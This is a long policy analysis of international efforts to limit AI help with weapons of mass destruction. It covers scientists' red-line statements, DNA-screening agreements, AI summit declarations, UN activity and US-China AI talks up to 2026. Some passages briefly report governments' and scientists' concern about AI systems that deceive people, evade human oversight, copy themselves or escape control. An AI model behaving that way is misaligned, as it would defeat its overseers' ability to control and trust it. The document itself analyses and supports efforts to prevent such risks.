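Governments would probably object most to the word "actors", which covers terrorists but doesn't exclude states. If an AI system substantially helped an American or Chinese weapons laboratory design a better warhead, it would cross the red line. No nuclear power has much reason to accept that. The scientists thus agreed to a broader limit than keeping these weapons from terrorists, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears that rival powers share that narrower aim.

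For enforcement, they also wanted governments to register the most capable models and training runs, and to allow access to global markets only if a country's rules passed an international audit. That would be a deep commitment in Downs and colleagues' sense, because a country would have to let outsiders judge its regulations and could lose exports if it failed.

### From Venice to London

At the third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, scientists tried to turn the red lines into a procedure. The text is in Gardels's magazine article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited tests. Above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the probability of harm is low, and a state could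 require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. This is a sensible way to deal with the vagueness of "substantially", although somebody would still have to set the thresholds.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the participants turned to deception by AI systems and the possibility that such systems could escape human control, and gave weapons much less attention than in Beijing. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists three requests: that governments require safety assurances from developers, that countries set verifiable red lines, and that researchers find ways to build systems that are safe from the start.

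The fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, returned to the threat from human attackers. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the statement in English and in an official Chinese translation. The signatories asked states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They treated cyberattacks as the nearer danger. On current trends, they expected non-state actors with very little capacity to gain some state-level means of attack within a year, and they thought some damage was already likely. They said biology was following "on a slower timeline". They made no recommendations about chemical or nuclear weapons.

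The scientists began with hospitals, power grids and air traffic control, which is some evidence that biology isn't the obvious starting point. A limit on help with weapons of mass destruction could still be the easiest to agree on, since the most urgent danger isn't necessarily the one that rival powers can most easily agree to limit.

They also asked for a firmer rule on cyberattacks. Governments and developers would set thresholds that trigger tests and delay a release, and would put them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They considered delay especially important for open-weight models. They proposed no delay for biology, but wanted developers of open-weight models to work on filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. They conceded that filtering would not be a lasting solution by itself.

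However, they also wrote that, until defences improve, only vetted users should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities. Developers cannot vet the users of a model that anyone can download, so the recommendation, taken literally, rules out openly releasing any model with those capabilities, although the signatories did not draw this conclusion. If they meant it, the Chinese scientists among them endorsed a rule that could badly hurt Chinese developers, and this would be the most substantive point in any of the five statements.

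The English and Chinese versions of the London text define non-state actors differently. In English they are individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. In Chinese they are actors without government authorisation. The English definition seems to include hackers contracted by an intelligence service, while the Chinese one excludes them because a government authorised them. The difference may be an accident of translation, but it would matter a lot in an official agreement on cyberattacks, since under the Chinese definition a government could hire private hackers and still claim to respect the limit. It matters less in biology, where few governments would want to license a private group to make a pathogen.

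### The DNA supplier as a checkpoint

Biosecurity specialists have produced their own texts. In July 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, published *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*. Its 43 signatories include Yao, the AI researcher Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, and Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. They warned that AI could help less skilled people cause harm and skilled people design pathogens worse than any in nature, and that it might help attackers evade the systems that detect outbreaks. The signatories asked governments, companies and scientists to develop "governance mechanisms" and "technical guardrails", but they did not state a limit that anyone must respect, so the text is more a shared assessment of the risks than a red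 line.

NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) went further in February 2026. As NTI explains, their joint statement came out of a Track II meeting of American and Chinese experts in Beijing the previous November. CACDA and NTI's *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity* contains seven calls to the international community:

1. Make it a shared priority to stop non-state actors from misusing modern biology.
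2. Assess emerging biological risks together, including those from AI.
3. Invest in biosecurity, including technical guardrails for AI in biology.
4. Require companies that make DNA to screen orders and customers.
5. Help experts write common standards for overseeing research that could also serve as a basis for weapons.
6. Build national and international frameworks against mirror life, meaning organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.
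7. Keep training young biosecurity specialists.

The fourth call, for screening DNA orders, is the most important. A model can suggest a genetic sequence, but using it requires physical DNA, which many laboratories order from specialist companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous agents and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Biology has no control point as good as nuclear material, but DNA orders may come closest. Screening works whichever model the attacker used, so experts can support it without restricting China's open-weight models or slowing American AI laboratories.

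Mandatory screening would cost DNA companies money and lose them some customers, so governments that introduced it would be doing more than making a declaration. But the two organisations want the requirements "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". Resolution 1540 also left the details to each state, and the result was uneven. DNA screening is another weakest-link problem, because an attacker can order from the least careful supplier. The signatories of the 2025 statement also expected AI to help people get dangerous sequences past screening.

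The statement covers only biology and mentions only non-state actors as the threat. It has no rule on what an AI model must refuse. Its one absolute prohibition is a red line for biologists, that nobody should ever create mirror life. American and Chinese experts thus agreed that terrorists must not get biological weapons, and preferred to apply the strictest controls to DNA.

Experts from more countries had reached a similar position two months earlier. INHR, a Geneva-based organisation, drew its *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) from a dialogue it runs with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The document's endorsers include three organisations from China, as well as Concordia AI, St Petersburg State University and the United Services Institution of India. One of its twenty recommendations is that governments adopt screening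 policies for DNA makers and their customers, and another is that they share information about threats to help counter-terrorism. The document is much more cautious about open models, recommending only that governments "consider" when it might be appropriate to regulate those with worrying capabilities. INHR notes that the recommendations do not necessarily reflect every participant's views.

The London scientists also called for comprehensive, mandatory DNA screening as "an immediate priority", so three groups with Chinese and Western members made similar requests within five months. This is probably the firmest point of agreement in all these texts, but the requirement would apply to DNA suppliers, not AI developers.

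### A campaign for red lines in general

On 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, civil society organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asks governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Bengio, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

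The campaign offers examples of red lines without endorsing any. One example is a ban on deploying any system that would "facilitate the development" of weapons of mass destruction or breach the biological or chemical convention. The reference to the conventions closely follows the Beijing wording, but the rest is stricter. "Development" covers more than "design", and without "substantially" even slight help might count. It is easier to collect 300 signatures when the text leaves such choices to diplomats, so the signatures are evidence that many people want red lines but little evidence of which ones they want.

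The organisers have better evidence from their workshops. They held six in five countries over about six months, and report that the same six dangers came up every time: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and harm to children. They write that these "surfaced independently". That seems overstated, because the campaign's organisers were involved in the workshops and many participants would have known the existing lists. The campaign names representatives from the European Union, Britain, India, Japan and several other places, but none from the American or Chinese governments.

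The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a closed session of 76 experts from 16 countries at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London in December 2025. The experts identified seven areas for red lines, though the organisers state that not everyone supported the specific proposals. The group described the danger as AI that helps "both state and non-state actors" with weapons of mass destruction. Several participants wanted to rely on existing weapons treaties and ask courts to apply them to AI, because a new treaty might be weaker.

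This report offers some support for the view that the weapons line is easier to agree on than others. The Future Society calls the existing treaties a "unique opportunity" for coordination, and lists one major obstacle to a red line on weapons, compared with six for loss of control. Counting obstacles is a crude method, though, and this one is large. Major powers compete over AI and see strategic value in offensive weapons of this kind, so they have a strong reason to avoid restraint. That problem arises mainly because the group included states. The argument from interests in the previous section still holds for terrorists alone.

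### Who was in the room

The number of joint texts overstates how many people agree, because some people signed several of them. Bengio and Yao signed the statements of all five dialogues, the 2025 statement on biology and the Global Call. Weiwen Zhang signed the statement on biology, and the Tianjin centre where he works endorsed the INHR recommendations. This is a fairly small community of people who know one another, and a new statement from them partly repeats the last.

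The organisers also chose people who were likely to get along. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is a manual for such meetings, and Fynn Heide went on to lead the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. The manual advises organisers to invite people who will "engage constructively", for instance because they are keen to work with others on safety. It recommends including a mix of views about the other country, so that nobody can dismiss the meeting as a gathering of doves. It also suggests spending little time on military uses of AI, because discussing national security encourages people to think that one side can gain only if the other loses. This is good advice for a productive meeting, but it means that participants can agree without settling the question most likely to divide their governments, which is whether a limit applies to a state's own weapons.

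Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American ones. For example, they describe the Beijing Academy of AI, which helped host the 2024 meeting, as a "quasi-government organization" with central and municipal funding. Its chairman signed the Beijing red lines, as did Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. These ties may limit what Chinese participants can say, but they also make their signatures better evidence of what the Chinese government would accept, since people in that position would probably not sign a text it strongly opposed. An American professor's signature is almost no evidence of what the US government would accept, because she can sign whatever she likes.

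Companies were just as unevenly represented. The signatories in Beijing included the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic signed there, though an Anthropic researcher joined the later statements from Venice and Shanghai. So the red lines at first had more visible support from China's AI industry than from America's, the opposite of what many American critics of such talks would expect.

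### Did any of the words reach a government?

On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). They met senior officials again after the Shanghai dialogue. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials. The organisers mention no similar meetings with senior American officials in their accounts of the first four dialogues. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang claims that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as a reference for their policies. He is well placed to know, but he helped found the series and names no specific law or regulation.

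Similar language appears in official texts. The chair's statement at China's main AI conference in July 2026 urged countries to "prevent the abuse and malicious use of AI" and warned of possible threats to critical infrastructure (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026). The statement came three months after the London dialogue and shares its concern with cyberattacks. However, officials had many other reasons to worry about cyberattacks that summer, and the wording is too general to trace to the dialogue.

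The Beijing red lines mainly concern what an AI system can do, but lawmakers outside the two leading countries have mostly prohibited what people do with one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied rules in the European Union and nineteen other places without a leading AI developer. It found that prohibitions deal with uses nearly four times as often as with capabilities. A government can test a model's capabilities before release, whereas a ban on misuse usually takes effect only once someone has misused the model. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the study were in binding law.

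### The Cold War precedent

People who defend these dialogues usually point to the Pugwash Conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn the world about nuclear weapons, and two years later about thirty met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing several arms control agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Pugwash received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In July 2026 its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) brought together twenty specialists to discuss how AI affects nuclear risk.

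The argument is that scientists can work out a common understanding while their governments are barely speaking, and diplomats can use it when relations improve. Publication may also help. Guest and colleagues note that each side might otherwise skip precautions because it expects the other to do the same, which is the trust problem in the previous section's invented game. A joint statement shows each government that serious people on the other side share its fears. That should raise its confidence, but only a little, because the signatories do not decide what their government does.

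Guest and colleagues cite a less flattering history than the one Gardels tells. Soviet participants were closer to their government than American ones were to theirs. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism. Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks. Historians of the conferences have concluded that participants never really put aside their national loyalties, although the belief that scientists could do so helped preserve goodwill in bad years.

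A sceptic can add that the Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward success to claim, whatever scientists contributed to its text, because the Soviet Union signed it while expanding its own biological weapons programme. Some Soviet scientists could have discussed disarmament abroad sincerely but had no power to stop that programme. Scientists on either side today may be just as powerless, particularly over how their own armed forces use AI.

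Guest and colleagues also discuss the 1975 Asilomar meeting in California, which changed practice much more directly. Biologists met there to consider the hazards of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The American National Institutes of Health and similar bodies in other countries adopted recommendations from the meeting's summary statement. But the biologists were recommending rules for their own laboratories, and the institutes paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to the money. The scientists who signed the Beijing red lines mostly work at universities. Companies build the most capable models with their own money, so no funding agency can make them follow a scientific consensus.

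## What have summit declarations said, and who signed them?

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023, and each ended with a joint text. The United States, China and the European Union all signed two of these texts, neither of which mentions weapons. The only text that does is from Seoul in May 2024, and China did not sign it.

| Text | Date | Exact words on weapons | United States | China | European Union |
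|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | None. The nearest is concern about risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | A model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in the "development, production, acquisition or use of chemical or biological weapons" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | None | No | Yes | Yes |
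| New Delhi Declaration | 19 February 2026 | None. The nearest is a reference to "potential security aspects" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Governments "signed" these summit declarations only in the sense that they agreed to be listed under the text. No parliament ratified the declarations, and no court can enforce them. The lists show what each government was willing to say in public alongside the others, which is the second step of the test.

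### Bletchley: all three powers, no weapons

Britain published the first declaration on the opening day of its summit at Bletchley Park. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it, along with the European Union. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they wrote that they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

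That passage could equally cover bioterrorism, a laboratory accident or a state's own weapons programme. The declaration does not mention terrorists or the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Its signatories planned to build "respective risk-based policies" and accepted that these might differ from country to country. That resembles the parallel approach Sheehan later proposed, and it commits no signatory to any particular action. Still, Bletchley is the only one of the four texts in which the three powers together expressed concern about AI and biology. Some British politicians had opposed inviting China.

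### What the ministers wrote in Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is much more specific. In it, ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.

Two months earlier, the scientists in Beijing had drawn a red line around helping "actors" to "design" weapons of mass destruction. The ministers covered more kinds of help, including production and acquisition, so a model that coached a novice through laboratory work would count. But their passage covers fewer recipients and leaves out a government's own weapons scientists. States with armed forces to protect were always likely to prefer that version.

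The passage also describes a risk rather than prohibiting anything. Ministers did not promise that models would refuse such requests, or that developers would hold back a model that could answer them. They called the risk severe only "without appropriate mitigations", so a developer could release a model with dangerous knowledge if its safeguards were good enough. That is reasonable for a model that a company runs on its own computers. But users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the ministers did not say whether removable safeguards would be "appropriate".

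The preceding paragraph contains another limit. In it, the ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks for managing risks from "commercially or publicly available" models, which would not cover a model that a company or an army kept to itself.

The signatories also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, Resolution 1540 and human rights law, "in accordance with each state's obligations". Diplomats often use that phrase to make clear that they are adding no new obligations. These governments already had a duty to keep such weapons from terrorists, and they connected it to AI for the first time in a joint text of this kind.

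The passage refers to nuclear weapons only indirectly, through Resolution 1540, and the ministers did not cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nobody has publicly explained why. The more likely reason is that the drafters thought AI made the most difference in biology and chemistry. A less likely one is that India and Israel, both signatories that had stayed outside the treaty, preferred to avoid the subject. India had little reason to object to a sentence about terrorists and nuclear bombs, since it has for years sponsored a General Assembly resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

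Immediately after the weapons passage, the ministers wrote that "such severe risks" could also come from models that evade human oversight, deceive people or copy themselves without permission. The same governments accepted both paragraphs on the same day, so the Seoul statement is no evidence that states find it easier to agree on help with weapons than on loss of control.

### Why is China missing from the Seoul list?

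In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government listed the statement's signatories as the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. Brazil, China and Ireland were on the Bletchley list but not this one, and Mexico and New Zealand were new.

Chinese officials, academics and companies did attend in person in Seoul, according to the British announcement, and China took part in that day's discussions on AI safety. Britain said it looked forward to "continued engagement". The announcement does not explain why China's name is missing, and China does not appear to have given a public reason.

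The weapons passage probably isn't why China didn't sign the statement. China already belonged to the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions and had voted for Resolution 1540, so the passage only repeated duties China already had. Other parts of the statement asked for more. The ministers wanted AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to share their methods and data, and China had no national institute of that kind at the time. They also supported "credible external evaluations" of the most capable models.

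Thresholds may also have been a difficulty, because a country has reason to be careful about limits that its rivals help to set. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, a sceptical article for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, recalls that in conventional arms talks China used to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Officials who have made such proposals would expect other countries to make them too.

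The mention of human rights law is a weaker explanation, since China had accepted language on human rights at Bletchley. The hosts may also have settled the text with closer partners and never seriously sought China's signature. Brazil's absence has no public explanation either, and countries are sometimes missing from such lists for mundane reasons.

All of this is guesswork, but it affects what people can conclude from the Seoul statement. The statement is good evidence that the European Union and the Biden administration were willing to name weapons assistance as a severe risk, but not evidence either way about China.

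### The thresholds that never arrived

On its own, "meaningfully assist" is too vague to apply to a particular model. The Seoul ministers planned to work with companies, academics and others to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris. Ministers could keep this cautious promise by considering a proposal and rejecting it. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, made the promise sound firmer when she said countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Sixteen AI companies had made a separate promise about their own models the day before.

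To be useful, a threshold would have to specify a test, a comparison and an amount. For instance, governments could say that a model crosses the line if novices who use it complete a set of laboratory tasks twice as often as novices with only the internet. The choice of test matters because a government that tested novices on computer-based tasks, where AI has helped them a great deal, could restrict models that a government relying on laboratory trials would allow.

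The Paris summit produced no agreed thresholds, and the governments that signed in Seoul have not announced any since. The title of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) suggests that the French hosts had other priorities. A note at the top limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The Seoul ministers followed the same approach and still wrote about terrorists, so the note does not explain why the Paris statement leaves out weapons.

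The signatures in Paris were almost the reverse of those in Seoul. China signed along with around 60 other countries, while the United States and Britain did not, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025). JD Vance, the American vice president, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. Britain complained that the statement did not deal adequately with national security, so a country's absence from the list does not show that it opposed a limit on weapons assistance.

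All three powers came back together a year later in New Delhi, at the fourth summit and, according to Nolan (2026), the first in the Global South. The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) deals mostly with access to AI, skills, science and economic growth, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. On security, the countries agreed that it was still important to better understand the "potential security aspects" and recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures", but did not mention weapons or thresholds.

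The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February that officials circulated in Brussels, has the same paragraph on security as the final declaration. So nobody cut a weapons passage in the final week. That draft was already a revision, though, and an earlier version could have been stronger.

Russia, Iran and Israel also endorsed the New Delhi text, and the total reached 91 countries and organisations within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Iran and Israel could both sign this declaratory agreement because it required so little of either. But the three powers did not necessarily disagree about weapons in New Delhi. India had made development the summit's theme, and perhaps nobody proposed a passage on weapons.

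### Two resolutions and a dialogue at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on AI through the UN General Assembly, which includes every member state. The American one, in March, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Chinese one, in July, called for helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. Each power co-sponsored the other's resolution, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote.

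The two General Assembly resolutions show that the United States and China could agree on AI at the UN when the subject was development. Neither resolution deals with weapons assistance. Both apply only to the non-military domain, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

The American position hardened in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A shared limit on weapons assistance would not require such control, since each country could enforce it at home. But the American position makes it harder to imagine a UN body that would define the limit or check compliance.

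China wants the opposite. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, its ambassador Jia Guide called for the UN to be the "main channel", Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports. He spoke mainly about helping countries build capacity and about their right to choose AI products without taking sides. This is partly a sales pitch, since countries with that right could choose Chinese products.

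António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened the dialogue with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. A UN panel of independent scientists presented a preliminary report the same day and warned that safeguards were falling behind what AI can do (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)). The specific harms speakers raised were closer to everyday life. Guterres emphasised children's safety, and General Assembly president Annalena Baerbock spoke about sexual deepfakes of women and girls, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

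None of these reports mentions weapons of mass destruction. Xinhua is China's state news agency and had reasons to dwell on inclusion and development, so a delegate may well have raised the subject without Xinhua reporting it. But a pledge on weapons by the whole conference would have been hard to leave out. 王 and 陈 (2026) write in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* that the General Assembly set up the dialogue so that AI governance would reflect the concerns of all countries, and that its second session will be in New York in May 2027. Many of those countries have no advanced models and are more worried about being left behind.

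Lewis argues that any agreement without China would have limited value, and that the UN is the wrong place to start because each additional participant makes a meaningful agreement less likely. The summits only partly support his claim about the number of participants. Of the three texts that the United States signed, New Delhi's had by far the most signatories and was the vaguest on security. But Bletchley and Seoul had almost the same number of participants, and only Seoul produced a sentence on weapons.

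The five permanent members discussed Resolution 1540 among themselves before the full Security Council adopted it. A limit on AI could follow the same route, with the powers negotiating among themselves first and finishing the agreement at the UN. This is compatible with Lewis's advice not to begin there.

His other conditions are harder to meet. The powers would have to see the same danger and agree that it needed a joint response. He thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis made them see the danger of nuclear weapons, and that nothing comparable has happened with AI. He also doubts that AI changes much in biology, because biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable, and may infect the people who use them. That argument is less reassuring for the public than for a general, because an attacker who wants to kill at random, or who expects to die, may not care where the disease spreads. His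 short list of past uses also leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States.

### Trump's plan to verify the biological weapons ban

On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He was proposing to use AI rather than limit it, but the proposal was aimed at the convention's greatest weakness, its lack of verification.

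The proposal also seemed to reverse American policy. Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that talks on verification had been stalled since 2001, when the United States refused to support a plan that had taken years to negotiate. Russia called Trump's idea "brilliant", although it had long spread false claims about laboratories in Ukraine that worked with the United States. Some specialists think true verification may be impossible with or without AI, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon. Fluegel wanted diplomats to worry less about this problem and use the president's interest while it lasted.

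Trump's speech did not lead to much. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, written by a specialist with 29 years of experience at the convention's meetings, reports that he spent less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech on the subject, and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan afterwards. When the convention's members met in Geneva that December, the United States held a lunchtime event but submitted no working paper.

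Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told that audience how AI might help countries complete their voluntary reports, spot worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph, and did not connect it with AI. DNA screening is also what American, Chinese and other experts agree on most clearly in their unofficial statements, but DiNanno did not propose an agreement on it for the other governments to sign.

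Russia, which had praised Trump's idea, blocked the agenda of the official meeting, and the meeting ended after one day instead of three. The week before, a working group on strengthening the convention had failed to finish its report. The draft report included a new group to develop verification measures, possibly legally binding ones. That group would have been an obvious place to discuss an American proposal.

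In August 2026, that working group made progress on a system for reviewing new science and technology but remained deeply divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials and know-how, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some countries mostly wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse transfers. The group then had five days of negotiation left before it had to report to a review conference in 2027.

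On 7 December 2026, more than fourteen months after Trump's speech, Guterres told the group by video that AI was making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain, and that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). All three powers say they oppose biological weapons, but they have not yet agreed on how to verify compliance with the existing ban.

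### The G7 and the G20

The G7's members are the United States, Japan, Canada and four European countries, and the European Union also takes part. China is not a member, so a G7 text could not show agreement among all three powers. It could show whether the United States and Europe still wanted to issue joint statements about AI help with weapons of mass destruction after the Seoul summit.

When the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, in June 2026, they were concerned about access to American AI models. Anthropic had just closed access to its two strongest models, saying the American government had demanded that foreigners not use them. The leaders issued a statement promising closer work on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and they discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a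 Danish account based on Reuters, mentions no pledge on weapons. In the separate *G7 leaders' statement on geopolitical issues* (2026), which the UK government published, the leaders insisted that Iran must never obtain a nuclear weapon and called for North Korea to give up its own, but did not mention AI.

The G20 includes all three powers and would be a more useful forum. The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and planned a leaders' summit in Miami for mid-December, after Guterres's message to Geneva.

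The United States, China and Europe have not all agreed to any summit declaration or General Assembly resolution on AI that mentions help with weapons of mass destruction. The closest text is Security Council Resolution 1540, which binds China, the United States and every member of the European Union but does not mention AI. A joint statement applying it to AI models would add little to what the United States and Europe accepted in Seoul. Such a statement therefore looks easy to obtain, but for the same reason signing it would prove very little unless the three also agreed on what a model must refuse or what a developer must test.

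## What have American and Chinese leaders agreed?

American and Chinese leaders have agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In 2024 they also affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording that both governments have published doesn't include a promise that AI models will refuse to help anyone obtain weapons of mass destruction. The closest statement is a remark by the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in May 2026 about keeping powerful models from non-state actors. China did not repeat it in its announcement of the same talks.

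### Geneva, Lima and Busan

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, writes that they covered AI's risks, its global governance and other matters of mutual concern. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the White House said its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had objected to American restrictions on China's AI.

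Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026) quotes this American wording in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* Sun describes the consensus more broadly, as a principle that nuclear weapons must always be under human control. The American wording covers only the decision to use a weapon, so a computer could still help to detect a missile or suggest a response. Sun doesn't seem to expect more than that, and considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

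In the Lima sentence, the two presidents named a specific weapon and limit, which makes it a useful standard for judging the later meetings. It does not cover what information a model may give a terrorist.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, and both sides said afterwards that they would continue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI. But their governments held no formal talks on AI's risks for two years after the Geneva meeting.

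### What Bessent said in May, and what China left out

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, but it gave no details of what the talks would cover. Bessent ranked talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, along with trade and investment, and said that they would aim to halt the "proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter issue on the summit, covers both the announcement and Bessent's remarks. On 19 May the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that the two leading AI powers needed to work together to promote AI and improve its governance, according to Zhu (2026).

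Bessent's remark is the best public evidence that the two governments have discussed something like the weapons red line, but he was describing a different limit. The red line restricts what a model may do for anyone who asks, whereas Bessent wanted to restrict who gets the model. He presumably meant to keep it from terrorists and criminals, although his words would also cover every company, university and hobbyist, since none of them is a state. Nobody can keep an open-weight model from terrorists and criminals, so if Bessent was serious, China would have to stop its developers from openly releasing their strongest models.

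That would be a good reason for Beijing not to repeat his words. Or he may have been telling reporters about an American goal that the Chinese side had heard but not accepted. He may not have been thinking mainly of biological weapons either. Anthropic had released Mythos in April, and Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had raised high-level concern in both countries.

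Chinese officials had hinted at a broader agenda before the summit. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said that the two countries should check the brakes before setting off. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the likely agenda had narrowed to three risks, including the risk that AI systems might fail unexpectedly or escape control.

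By July the reported agenda had changed again, and it did not include biological weapons. Asia Times (2026), drawing on Reuters, said the governments would discuss how to regulate models that could reshape military power, enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upend labour markets.

### AI becomes a trade topic

Bessent had expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the summit. They began about four months after it, on 20 September, when he met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices.

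A few days earlier, Bessent had said he was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks" and expected them to cover both open-weight and closed models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). This time he didn't mention non-state actors. AI was on the agenda alongside trade, rare earths and other economic issues.

At the meeting, the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Bessent said the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a report on trade that mentions AI only in its headline and in one sentence at the end, which gives no details.

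China's commerce ministry later called this the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, while the officials leading the New York talks were also negotiating tariffs. That has some advantages for AI safety, because Bessent and He are powerful and meet often, but either side can withhold a safety concession until it gets something in return on trade.

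### Three days in Washington

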